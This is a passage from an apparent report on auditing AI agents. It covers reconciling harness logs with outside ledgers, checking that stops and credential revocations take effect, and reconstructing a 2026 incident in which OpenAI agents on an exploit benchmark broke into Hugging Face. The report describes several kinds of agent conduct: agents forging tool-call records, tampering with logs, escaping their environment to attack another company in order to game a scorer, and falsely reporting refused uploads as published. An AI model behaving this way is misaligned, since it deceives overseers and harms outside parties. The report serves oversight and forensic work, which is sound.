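The last column counts logs in which the program wrongly treated an entry as false. The program also correctly reported missing tool calls in 15 of the 84 clean logs.

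In the DeepSeek runs, the program found all 28 rewrites, 43 of 44 omissions and 38 of 43 fabrications. Three of the missed fabrications repeated text that was already in the ledger. The other two were in parts of the log that the rules don't cover, such as the user's prompt.

#### The 37 false alarms

Most of the 37 false alarms came from the last tool result of a run. The harness logs that result but doesn't pass it to the model. The proxy receives only results that are passed to the model, so the log contains an entry missing from the model side of the ledger. Dai and colleagues had anticipated this for one log format and exempted it. After reading the new logs, they extended the exemption to two more formats, which accounts for most of the drop from 37 false alarms to 1.

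The extension is reasonable, but it makes the figure of 1 in 115 hard to interpret, because rules adjusted to fit a set of logs will raise few alarms on those logs. An operator who builds a comparison for a new harness should expect a first result closer to 37.

For the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues therefore finalized every rule and exemption and recorded a fingerprint of the file before the first run. The program then found all 19 fabrications, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions, and flagged none of the 84 clean logs.

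The missed rewrite changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the last tool result of a run, which the exemption covers. Each exemption removes false alarms by leaving some entries out of the comparison. A team whose agents finish by running a test would be exempting the result it cares about most, so it should have another record of that result.

Dai and colleagues later ran cline and opencode under the same rules, with no additions. The program found 52 of 56 alterations, but that total depends on a correction to the scoring. Their planned scoring script could not properly read exported copies of opencode's database, so it counted only 3 of 8 omissions as found. After they decoded the exports, the count was 8 of 8.

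The program raised no false alarms in 84 logs, but the true rate could still be above zero. If the runs were independent, a true rate as high as 3.5% would produce no alarms in 84 logs about one time in twenty. At that rate, a company with 10,000 agent sessions a day could face 350 false alarms daily. The rules were strict enough to catch mismatched logs, though. When Dai and colleagues compared 199 clean logs with the ledger of a run on a different task, the program flagged every one.

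The researchers also gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to write false entries that would pass. The model found one general weakness. The researchers then fixed it, but the fix caused a few false alarms.

Recording added little overhead. The proxy delayed each call to the model by about a millisecond. The ledger needs to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the logs it checks. The prototype stored 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the prototype kept every version.

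### Why both recording points were needed

A recorder at the model connection captures whatever the harness sends to the model, even if it is false. Dai and colleagues tested this on 14 runs of mini-swe-agent by inserting a small program that replaced a failing test's output with passing output before either the model or the log received it. The test failed in 11 of the runs, so the replacement took effect in those.

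In those 11 runs, the log matched the model side of the ledger because both contained the same false result. On the environment side, the recorder had the real *exit code* of each test, which is the number a program returns to the operating system when it finishes, zero for success and any other number for failure. The exit code contradicted the reported pass in all 11 runs, and the same check raised no alarm in 14 ordinary runs.

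The ledger could make a reader's judgement worse. In two of the 14 runs, the agent never fixed the bug. Working from the harness's log and the final code changes, E1 correctly reported both as unfixed. When it also had the ledger, it reported both as fixed. The ledger accurately recorded what the harness had sent, but the result the harness sent was false. Two runs are too few to establish a pattern, but a reader may plausibly take a false statement as confirmed when it appears in a second record.

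The environment record alone would not have been enough, because it shows which processes ran and which files changed, but not what the model wrote or which tool calls the harness refused to run. A refused call starts no process and changes no file, so of the two places to record from outside the harness, often only the model connection contains a trace of it.

### The provider's copies

The operator owns the ledger and could rewrite it, but the provider hosting the model keeps its own copy of each call, which the operator can't change. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs. Every copy matched the ledger byte for byte, and the comparison gave the same findings whichever copy it used.

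The provider's copies let an auditor check the model side of the ledger without trusting the operator. They can't be used to check the environment side, because the provider never sees the agent's processes or files. The copies would also have contained the 11 false test results, because the harness sent those results to the provider.

Providers may not return a copy of every call. When Dai and colleagues ran cline and opencode, which receive replies in a continuous stream, the provider returned copies of only 192 of 268 calls for cline and 234 of 316 for opencode. Every copy it returned matched. Operators who plan to rely on these copies should test beforehand that they can retrieve them, and collect them promptly. Dai and colleagues collected the copies for the 84 runs within 24 hours.

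### The calls that SWE-agent dropped

The comparison also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent rejected some replies without logging them. In its 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls (9%) were missing from the harness's log.

The limit of one call per turn accounts for 21 of the 37. SWE-agent rejected 14 more because GPT-5.5 had added a "timeout" argument that the harness doesn't allow. The other two remain unexplained.

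The pattern points to a fault rather than concealment, because whether a call went missing depended on its format, not on what it would have done. Someone hiding misconduct would be expected to drop the calls that revealed it. An auditor who finds missing entries can also check whether format predicts which ones are missing.

The log omits the rejected calls, which hides what the model attempted. If one of those calls had been a forbidden upload, a reviewer reading the log would have seen neither the attempt nor the refusal. The omission doesn't make the log wrong about which commands were carried out, because the rejected calls never ran.

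The amount missing from the logs also depended on the model. With Claude Sonnet 5, the comparison found 4 misleading SWE-agent logs out of 28. It found 12 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 with GPT-5.5, the latter under the thresholds fixed beforehand. Switching to a model that formats its calls differently can make a log less complete, so an operator should repeat the comparison after every such switch.

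Before exemptions, 227 of the study's 365 unaltered logs differed from the ledger, but only 33 would have misled a reader. Many of the harmless differences were final tool results or outputs that a harness had shortened. Treating every difference as suspicious would have flagged most of the unaltered logs.

### Earlier systems that compared records

Computer scientists had built systems on this principle well before AI agents. In PeerReview, the system for networks of machines that replays each machine's log, Haeberlen and colleagues also made the two parties to every message commit to having logged it:

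1. The sender records the message in its log, and attaches a signed fingerprint that covers the new entry and everything before it.
2. The receiver checks the signature, records the message together with that fingerprint, and returns a signed fingerprint of its own log.
3. Each side now holds evidence of what the other's log must contain.

A machine can't forge an incoming message, because it would need the sender's signature. It also can't drop a message it has acknowledged, because its log would no longer match the fingerprint it already sent. Other machines, called witnesses, collect these fingerprints and check that they all belong to one log, in case a machine keeps different versions for different partners.

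If a machine has not acknowledged a message, PeerReview treats the machine only as suspected, because a slow network would look the same. It drops the suspicion if the machine answers later. Delays can also cause mismatches between an agent's log and the gateway's. An email in the agent's log at 23:59 may have no matching entry in the gateway's log for that day because the gateway delivered it after midnight, so the auditor should check a little past the end of the period before calling the email unmatched.

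PeerReview has to be built into each application. *Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) removed that requirement by placing the recorder beneath a virtual machine that runs unmodified software. The recorder logs every message, and details such as the timing of interrupts, so that an auditor can reproduce the run exactly. The auditor checks the log against signed fingerprints that arrived with earlier messages, then replays it on a trusted copy of the software.

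The auditor doesn't have to trust the recorder. If the machine's owner changes the log, it no longer matches the fingerprints. If the owner has instead changed the software in a way that affects its messages, the replay produces different messages from the ones the auditor received.

Haeberlen and colleagues tested the idea on Counterstrike, an online shooting game. They downloaded 26 cheats, and the method could detect all of them without prior knowledge of how they worked. It lowered the game's frame rate by 13% and produced about 148 MB of compressed log per hour. To save time, an auditor can replay only some segments of a long run. But a fault in an unchecked segment may permanently change the machine's state, and replaying later segments won't reveal the fault.

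Replay and reconciliation detect different faults. Replaying SWE-agent against its published code would have shown nothing wrong, because the published code discards those replies. Comparing its log with the messages it received shows that the replies are missing. A harness whose log matches the outside record may still be running modified software.

### Limits

Every task in Hearsay was a programming task of at most seven minutes. Agents that work for days are likely to restart, hand work to other agents and repeatedly summarize their own history, and each of these creates entries that may appear in only one record. Even in the short runs, aider kept some summaries from the model in memory and never wrote them to its log. Nobody has measured how many exemptions a week-long session would need.

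The same team ran the agents, kept the ledger and made the comparison. In a dispute between two companies, each might hold only part of the evidence and have reasons to withhold some of it. Dai and colleagues assume the operator is honest, except in the test with the provider's copies.

The environment side of the ledger recorded the exit codes of processes but not their output. If someone changed the number of rows in a final report while the program still ended normally, neither the ledger nor the provider's copies would reveal the change.

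Reconciling the two records also can't reveal an event missing from both. Suppose the agent asks a cloud service to set up a nightly copy of a customer file to another account. The record of the model connection and the process log would both show the request, but neither would show the copying, which happens on the service's computers after the session has ended. The records would be the same even if the service accepted the request and never made the copies.

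## Checking that a block, approval or stop took effect

The records of the nightly copy end at the request. An enforcement log also omits the result, because a control logs its decision before the result, which often occurs on computers the operator doesn't run. An auditor therefore needs a record of the effect suited to each kind of control event.

The auditor also has to decide when an action counts as having happened. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a study of the approval and stop functions in agent software, uses the *commit point*, after which the tool can't take the action back by itself. An email reaches it when the program hands over the message for delivery, and a payment when the program sends the request that captures the money. A refusal took effect if the action never reached its commit point. An approval worked as intended if the action reached that point only after someone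 had approved it.

| Control event | Entry the control writes | Effect record that would confirm it | Who writes that record | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "Upload blocked" | A complete list of uploads without the file | The storage service | Whether the file left by another route |
| Permission | "Upload allowed" | An upload receipt with the file's fingerprint | The storage service | What the recipient did with the file |
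| Approval | "Email approved", with a name and time | A later delivery to the approved recipient with the approved attachment | The mail gateway | Whether the approver read the attachment |
| Credential revocation | "Key revoked" | Refusals of the old key wherever it used to work | Each service that accepted the key | Whether other services still accept it |
| Stop | "Agent stopped" | A process list without the agent or its programs, and no later activity outside | The host's operating system and the outside services | Whether work continues somewhere nobody checked |

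A permission or an approval should lead to an action that leaves a receipt. Refusals, revocations and stops are harder to confirm because they are meant to keep something from happening.

Checking an approval also depends on the order of events. In the email case, the server recorded the approval three seconds before the agent logged the email. If the two machines' clocks could differ by five seconds, those times would not show which came first. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, an experiment on withdrawing agents' permissions, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) required the clocks of all 16 machines to agree within 10 milliseconds.

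### Actions that happened anyway

Khan tested six open-source agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Each test was a very small program with no language model. A simulated action added one line to a log at its commit point, so Khan could compare when the action happened with when the control responded.

| What the framework reported | What happened in the test | Frameworks affected |
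|---|---|---|
| Paused for approval | An action took effect during the pause | All five that can pause before an action |
| Rejected | The rejection came too late to prevent that action | The same five |
| Approved and resumed | An earlier action took effect a second time | Two of the five tested |
| Cancelled | An action took effect afterwards | All six, in at least one configuration |
| Timed out | An action took effect afterwards | Three of six |

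A log of such a run could accurately read "paused, rejected, closed" even though the action had already happened. A faster answer from the reviewer could not have prevented the action, because it finished before the framework could accept an answer. The third row is a reason to count receipts instead of just checking that one exists, since a single approval may involve two deliveries.

The faults are avoidable. LlamaIndex Workflows passed the timeout test, and OpenAI's kit rejected a timeout it could not enforce. It is less clear how often they matter in practice. When Khan connected real models to unmodified frameworks, an action took effect during an approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. On τ-bench, an existing benchmark of customer-service tasks, the models did not normally trigger the fault.

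### Judging runs by files and receipts

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested controls on a coding agent and judged the results without using the controls' own logs. Each run followed the same procedure:

1. They recorded the state of the agent's workspace and put a fresh marker in a file that stood for a secret.
2. They started two local web services, one approved and one forbidden, which saved a receipt for every request that arrived.
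3. The agent attempted its task.
4. They compared the final files with the initial ones and searched the receipts for the marker.

The first set had 11 tasks and the second had 30. The researchers ran every task twice in each of five configurations, for a total of 110 runs in the first set and 300 in the second. One configuration had no controls, one checked the agent's proposed actions, and one used a sandbox without network access. The last two combined these controls and let a program on the host send approved requests for the agent. In the attack tasks, the agent's working material contained instructions to do something the user had not asked for. The other tasks were ordinary.

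A run counted as successful if its files met a condition fixed in advance and, for tasks that required an upload, the approved service had a receipt. The files passed in 356 of the 410 runs. In 14 of those, the service had no receipt because the required upload never arrived, so 342 runs succeeded.

All 14 were ordinary uploads in the set-up with only the sandbox. Judged by the saved files alone, that set-up appeared to complete all 8 ordinary runs in the first set and all 24 in the second, the same as with no controls. The receipts showed that it completed only 6 of 8 and 12 of 24, because the sandbox had stopped legitimate work without any sign of this in the saved files.

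The agent's own account would also have been misleading. In a later experiment of 12 runs, a check on the content of outgoing messages refused four uploads. Each time, the agent reported that it had published the message, and it did not try again. The service had no receipt for any of the four.

An empty list of receipts doesn't show that a control prevented anything, either. In the first set, half of the 14 attack runs with no controls had no unwanted effect, so some of the sandbox's 14 harmless runs would probably have been harmless without it. To credit a control with preventing an action, an auditor needs evidence that the agent attempted it, a record of the refusal, and an effect record showing that the action did not happen. The refusal record can also name the wrong control, since some refusals that the test system labelled "sandbox" came from a check in the harness, before the request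 reached the sandbox.

The observer was separate from the controls, but in another study of 72 runs its search of the receipts missed three disclosures of the planted secret. A wider search of the same receipts found them later. Two were in the set-up that only checked proposed actions, where it had first looked as if no secret got out. Singh and Srinivasa could correct the count because they had kept the content of the requests as well as a yes-or-no result for each run. An operator who saves only the result can't search again with a better method.

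Because the results come from one local model and tasks the researchers wrote themselves, they are weak evidence of how well any of these controls would work elsewhere. They are still good evidence that the choice of record changes the verdict.

### A stop, step by step

An operator who presses "stop" usually wants to know that nothing the agent started is still acting. Several things have to happen before that is true, and each has its own evidence.

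| Step | Evidence for it | What may still be active |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone issues the stop command | The control's entry | Everything |
| 2. The agent's process ends | The host's process list | Programs the agent started |
| 3. Its child processes end | The same list, checked for every program descended from the agent | Queued jobs, schedules and work given to other agents |
| 4. The operator cancels queued work | The queue's or scheduler's record of each job | Jobs that an outside service has already accepted |
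| 5. The operator revokes the credentials | Refusals at the services that used to accept them | Services working from an old copy of the permission |
| 6. Outside activity ceases | The services' access logs for a fixed period | Accounts and services missing from the operator's list |

An acknowledgement of the command belongs to step 1. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that cancelling a task is a request in both MCP and A2A, the two widely used protocols that connect agents with tools and with other agents. The acknowledgement shows that the other side accepted the request or tried to carry it out, but the task may still finish.

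Zhu and Wang compared three ways of stopping a worker program that had already scheduled an action. In both runs where they only cancelled the task, the worker acknowledged the cancellation and the action then took effect. In one run they also withdrew the worker's authority in a central ledger, and the action still took effect. When they added a barrier at the point where the action would take effect, the barrier rejected the action in both runs. The tests ran on one local system with simulated actions, and the full suite of 17 cases involves no outside service.

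#### An independent verifier

Lu (2026) gives the most complete description of steps 2 to 5 in *Safe AI Evaluation*, which covers shutting down agents during safety tests. The test environment records everything each agent starts, delegates or schedules, along with the permissions used, and stores the record where the agents can't change it. When a stopping condition is met, a shutdown controller works through the record, cancelling running and pending tasks, disabling schedules and revoking access. It also disables saved instructions or settings that could restart the work.

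A separate verifier then looks for running processes, pending tasks and access that still works. Neither the agents nor the shutdown software can change the verifier's criteria or records. In an emergency, the controller stops the agents first and the verifier checks afterwards, so checking never delays the stop. The verifier reports what it checked and what it could not resolve. Lu proposes the controller and the verifier as design patterns and has not tested them.

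Lu also describes a case where the steps have to change order. A program may start a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, so ending the agent's process would trigger that task. The operator has to disable the task before step 2. A complete record of what the agent has set up is therefore needed before the stop as well as after it.

#### A check on every request

A stop can also work by refusing the agent's next action, without waiting for its process to end. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes a system in which an agent must request authorization before each action, and the system checks a kill switch on every request. A stop therefore applies from the next request, whereas waiting for the agent's credential to expire would take minutes.

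Every action waits for the check, so it has to be fast. Oswal and Cadeddu also warn that operators hesitate to use a slow kill switch. If the authorization service is unreachable, the system refuses all actions, so an outage halts every agent it governs. The check can't recall an action it authorized just before the stop, and it has no effect on a program that acts without requesting authorization. The system runs in a small number of private pilots, but Oswal and Cadeddu report no measured results, including on how reliably or quickly it stops an agent.

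#### Revoking credentials

Step 5 looks like a single act, but Liu and colleagues divide it into six stages:

1. The issuer of the permission records the withdrawal.
2. The issuer's system queues a signed message about it.
3. A receiving server acknowledges the message.
4. The server verifies the message and stores it.
5. Every gateway that could accept the permission starts refusing it and confirms the change.
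6. During a set period, no action that depends on the permission takes effect through those gateways.

In the main test, two servers each passed revocations on to four gateways, and the researchers cut the link between one server and its gateways. That server still acknowledged and stored the revocation, so the first four stages were complete. But its gateways accepted all 112 calls assigned to them, out of 225 in total, and every accepted call took effect, half by writing a file and half by writing a database entry. With the link working, none of the 225 took effect. The counts were identical in all 30 repetitions, and again on a second set of machines.

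The share of about one half comes from the test set-up, in which one of two servers lost its gateways, so it doesn't indicate how often revocations fail in real systems. The test does show that a log entry reading "revocation delivered and stored" can be true while the old permission still works.

Liu and colleagues also tested a benchmark agent that could react to refusals. When the gateways enforced a revocation, the agent made 31 further calls across 20 runs, and none took effect. When the server stored the revocation but the gateways did not enforce it, the agent made 344 further calls across 20 runs, which produced 145 changes to files and databases.

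Some activity after a stop may be legitimate. Zhu and Wang describe a worker program that serves two users. If one user withdraws permission, the worker can continue the other's jobs, and ending the worker would destroy valid work. An auditor who finds the worker running therefore has to check whose permission its current job depends on. If the worker has moved a job from one user's permission to the other's, there should be a record of a new authorization for that job.

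A successful stop also does not undo what the agent has already done. If the agent changed another organization's system at 13:59 and the operator stopped the agent at 14:00, the operator still has to deal with the change separately.

### How long to watch, and where

A stop can take effect later than it was ordered. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on agents, would record the revocation and the actual end of activity as two timestamped events and measure the interval between them. An operator can find out when activity ended only by watching for long enough.

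Monitoring must continue until old authority can no longer produce an effect, even by the slowest route. The delay can be short for a gateway that checks for revocations at intervals. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) reports a test in which a gateway that checked every five seconds took 2.6 seconds on average, and at most 5.2, to start refusing every request. Someone who tested the old permission after one second would often have found it still working and might have concluded that the revocation had failed.

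Other delays are much longer. Suppose an operator stops an agent at 14:00 on Monday. Its access token, a temporary credential, is valid for another hour. A failed job may retry after 15 minutes, and the cloud service's nightly copy is due at 02:00. The service publishes its access log up to two hours late. By 17:00 the log will show any use of the token and any retry. The operator can't rule out the nightly copy before 04:00 on Tuesday, and then only if the copy starts on time. Waiting doesn't help with a job scheduled for the end of the month, so the operator has to find it in the scheduler and cancel it.

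Which channels are watched matters as much as how long they are watched. One way to list them is to write down every service that accepts each credential the agent held, then add the schedules and other agents it could reach. The resulting claim should state the channels and the period covered, for example "no activity under these three credentials at these four services from 14:00 on Monday through 02:00 on Tuesday". Liu and colleagues similarly limit their verdict to named gateways, listed calls and a period that has ended.

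The agent's own log is easy to read, but a lack of entries after a stop is weak evidence that the stop ended everything. If the stop worked, the log will have no further entries, but it will probably have none if a leftover job is still running either, because the harness that wrote it has ended. The storage service's log is better evidence because the job has to contact that service but can run without the harness. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the odds that the stop ended everything are 4 to 1 before anyone checks. If a leftover job would be missing from the agent's log 95% of the time, finding no entries there has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.95, or about 1.05, and raises the odds only to 4.2 to 1. If the same job would be missing from the storage service's log just 2% of the time, finding no entries there has a likelihood ratio of 50 and raises the odds to 200 to 1.

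An outside log can also be empty because it has stopped working. Oswal and Cadeddu found that a verifier in their own system had checked nothing for fifty days while its status showed it as ready. The status depended on the absence of errors, and a disconnected verifier produces none. An operator can check for this kind of failure by sending a harmless request from a separate test account at the start and end of the watch, and confirming that each request appears in the service's log.

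A test call with the revoked key lets the operator observe that the key no longer works, because the service should refuse the call and record the refusal. The operator has to test every gateway. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, four gateways never received the revocation, and a refusal from another gateway would not have shown this. The test call should be harmless if it succeeds.

Practising a stop increases confidence in it slowly. If *n* independent trials produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) at 95% confidence. Singh and Srinivasa calculate this upper limit for results with no observed harm, and get about 19% for 14 runs and 8% for 36. An operator would need 299 practice stops without a failure to bring the limit below 1%, and it would apply only to stops like the ones in the trials.

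The evidence may still be incomplete when monitoring ends. Zhu and Wang use three verdicts. A stop is confirmed if every listed route is closed and accounted for, and has failed if there is sound evidence that a route is still open. Any other result is indeterminate, and neither a timeout nor any number of retries can change it to confirmed. Liu and colleagues add that a late confirmation can't cancel a violation. If a gateway let an action through at 14:03 and confirmed the revocation at 14:05, the verdict remains "violated".

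Liu and colleagues tested looser rules than these on eight cases, only one of which was a completed revocation. A rule that treated the server's stored message as proof of completion was wrong in seven cases. A rule that waited for confirmation from every gateway was still wrong in five, because the period had not ended, the effect records were missing, or an action had taken effect. The researchers chose their own cases to include such faults, so the error rates would differ in practice.

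Some outside services provide no access log, no way to check for pending work and no confirmation that they have ended it. Zhu and Wang's verdict for such a service stays indeterminate however long the operator waits, unless the agent's authority there expires on its own. An operator who expects to need a confirmed stop has to check for these limits before giving the agent access.

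## Reconstructing an incident when some records may be false

After an unexpected incident, investigators have to use whatever records exist, and the agents under investigation may have written some of them. When an operator plans a stop, they can choose beforehand which records to watch.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is one such case. The OpenAI agents responsible were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit software flaws. They exchanged messages and reached the internet through Artifactory, the package server in OpenAI's test environment. Between 11 and 13 July they took over parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without identifying whose agents were responsible. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that the agents were its own and announced this the next day.

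OpenAI released a technical report in August, and Hugging Face published a technical timeline. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the timeline's summary. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found in records they examined on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, catalogues files that the agents left in public repositories.

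### Who wrote each record

| Record | Writer | Could the agents alter it? | What investigators used it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' transcripts | OpenAI's evaluation software | In part: some contain false tool-call records | What the agents did and why |
| Messages on Artifactory | The agents | Some tried; Wijk and colleagues saw no success but can't rule it out | How the agents cooperated |
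| OpenAI's server logs and alerts | Artifactory, a web cache and monitoring tools | Possibly: the agents became administrators of Artifactory | When agents reached the internet and took over servers |
| Hugging Face's platform logs | Its data-processing machines and its public interface | Possibly: the agents controlled some of those machines | What the agents reached |
| Logs on an outside sandbox | The agents and their tools | Probably: they had administrator rights there | Hugging Face's list of actions |
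| Files in public repositories | The agents; HiddenLayer's platform recorded the upload times | The originals, yes; nobody has reported that they reached HiddenLayer's copies | The agents' tools, stolen files and timing |
| Files in an account at a storage company | The agents | Yes, with a leaked login | Linking the two companies' investigations |

At both companies, agents may have been able to reach the logs for part of the incident. According to OpenAI, agents first obtained administrator rights on Artifactory on 26 June. OpenAI rebuilt the server on 6 July, but agents had broken into the rebuilt server by 13 July. At Hugging Face, an agent first ran a command on a production system at 16:07 UTC on 11 July. Agents later ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets and took full control of at least one machine. An entry from one of those workers is stronger evidence if it dates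 from before the takeover, or if the worker had already sent it to a separate store. Investigators therefore have to establish both who wrote each record and when the agents gained access to it.

### Recognising false entries

Agents tried to tamper with the logs of their own runs. Wijk and colleagues counted at least 96 transcripts with spoofed tool calls among roughly 1,300, or about 7%.

The clear cases were recognisable because the recorded output could not have come from the recorded command. The transcripts also contain the agents' reasoning, which the agents made little attempt to disguise. In one case, the agent's reasoning confirmed that its test had worked.

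All the false entries that Wijk and colleagues found came from small tests. A careful forgery would contain no obvious mismatch and could have been missed, so the 7% is a minimum. Readers in the Hearsay study missed many altered logs when they had nothing to compare them with. In this incident, a log kept outside the agents' containers would have allowed a direct comparison. But Wijk and colleagues had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure data and had to request what they needed.

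The false entries matter more for some claims than for others. Wijk and colleagues found that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Even if all 96 affected transcripts came from those agents and an auditor discarded every one, about 600 participants would remain. The false entries matter much more for a claim that a particular agent ran a particular command, because that claim may rest on just one of them.

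Most transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because containers had reset. To estimate the loss, Wijk and colleagues randomly sampled 100 messages from the Artifactory message board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, but that the transcripts captured only a little over 90% of the activity on the board. If the 90% estimate rests on the sample alone, its margin of error is about six percentage points.

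OpenAI gives a more reassuring account of the tampering, saying that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. That could be consistent with the 96 transcripts if graders and monitors read a different copy from the one OpenAI gave the investigators, or if OpenAI was describing different attempts. OpenAI does not explain the difference in its report. Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. An auditor would need to know which copy the graders read before relying on OpenAI's statement.

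Hugging Face's investigators also had to deal with misleading entries. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reviewed the case and lists "hallucinated log artifacts" among the signs of an AI-driven attack. Vectra AI, a security vendor, reports that Hugging Face had to separate real impact from decoy activity. Hugging Face could check such entries against the effects on its own platform.

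### Matching the two companies' records

The two companies investigated separately until 20 July. That day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company, and contacted Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. It had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

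This is the best-supported finding in the case because it does not depend on anything the agents wrote about themselves. The two companies independently found the same credentials, server name and account name, all of which are unusual details. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reports that Hugging Face couldn't identify the attacker. Its logs recorded the intrusion, but OpenAI had to connect it with a particular evaluation.

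| Question | Hugging Face's account | Accounts from OpenAI's records |
|---|---|---|
| When? | Recovered actions from 9 July, 02:28 UTC, to 13 July, 14:14 UTC | Internet access from 8 July; Hugging Face compromised from 11 to 13 July |
| Who? | An autonomous agent, later traced to OpenAI's models | About 700 agents, most running an internal research model and a few running GPT-5.6 Sol |
| By what route? | Through an outside sandbox and the pipeline that processes datasets | The same |
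| What did they reach? | Production clusters, the internal network and source code; five customer datasets linked to security benchmarks | The same kinds of system; four private code repositories; benchmark files and rows from private datasets |
| Why? | Inferred: to steal the test's solutions | OpenAI: to find solutions; Wijk and colleagues: mainly to learn how the scoring worked |

Hugging Face's figure of about 17,600 actions, which it groups into about 6,280 clusters, counts the actions it could recover, mainly from logs on the outside sandbox. Hugging Face retrieved those logs while it was stopping the intrusion. The agents had administrator rights on the machine that held them, so they could have removed or changed entries before then. Hugging Face also compared actions with its platform logs, but its summary does not give the number that matched. Some actions probably had no counterpart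 there because they never left the sandbox.

Other records support the general pattern. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists daily totals that peak at 7,677 on 11 July, about twice the total for any other day. Wijk and colleagues found that messages on OpenAI's Artifactory server also peaked on 11 July. Agents wrote both records, but a forger would have had to change logs in two places to produce the same peak.

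The start times are harder to reconcile. Hugging Face's first recovered action is from 02:28 UTC on 9 July, but OpenAI reports that agents first ran code on what appears to be the same sandbox at 08:30. Hugging Face's list includes submissions to the sandbox's evaluation service as well as commands, so agents may have been submitting files for hours before they could run code. OpenAI also records agents sharing instructions for exploiting the sandbox at 03:32, which suggests that they were already using it. The sandbox provider's logs could resolve the discrepancy.

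#### How many agents, and why

Hugging Face could establish what happened to its systems, but OpenAI held most of the evidence of how many agents took part and what they were trying to do. HiddenLayer had a similar difficulty. It retrieved 510 of the 544 files it had catalogued and noticed that the attacker kept repeating work, for instance by building the same login procedure at least three times. Its researchers could not tell whether this was due to limited memory, several agents working in parallel, or something else. The transcripts and messages at OpenAI show that hundreds of agents were active, but they do not rule out limited memory as another cause of the repetition.

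The accounts disagree about motive. Hugging Face believed the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions, and OpenAI also describes the attack as an attempt to find them. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had worked out how to produce valid answers within hours of starting the message board. The agents wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained those answers, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

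This explanation rests largely on what the agents wrote in their reasoning and messages. HiddenLayer's files give it some support from outside OpenAI. One of the agents' tools searched for terms naming the benchmark and the group that publishes its grading service. Another file contained feedback from the checker of an earlier evaluation. But an agent looking for solutions might have collected the same material, and HiddenLayer says its files cannot establish motive.

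### Limits of the independent investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited them back after they raised questions about the data. OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. Their scope excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May, the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response.

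OpenAI also supplied the records. It assembled about 285 transcripts for the early visits by searching for signs of the intrusion, then added an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the main message board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board could be missing from the larger set. The investigators could not run the internal model that produced most of the activity.

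The investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, because they had too much material to read in the time available. They checked samples by hand and found errors that had gone unnoticed for some time. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Using another company's model would have removed one obvious conflict of interest, although that model could also have made mistakes.

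OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report and limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They also acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected their judgement calls during drafting and editing, but they stand by their substantive findings.

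Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI asked for a review of only part of the events. OpenAI also did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents or answer Forlini's request for comment about it. Wijk and colleagues partly fill this gap by reporting that the instructions clearly told agents to use only the intended vulnerability. Forlini also found OpenAI's report less technical than Hugging Face's, which includes code and evidence from its systems.

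Other criticism concerns what OpenAI did with records it already had. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to an ExploitGym run, in which agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages. The on-call staff decided the run could continue. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

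OpenAI (2026) said in a July statement that it was also working with CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate its understanding of events. CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers, so its work is weaker independent support than Hugging Face's records. The restrictions barely weaken the finding that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because Hugging Face held matching evidence. They matter more for the findings about the number of agents and their motives, because OpenAI held and selected most of the records behind them.

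### An order of work

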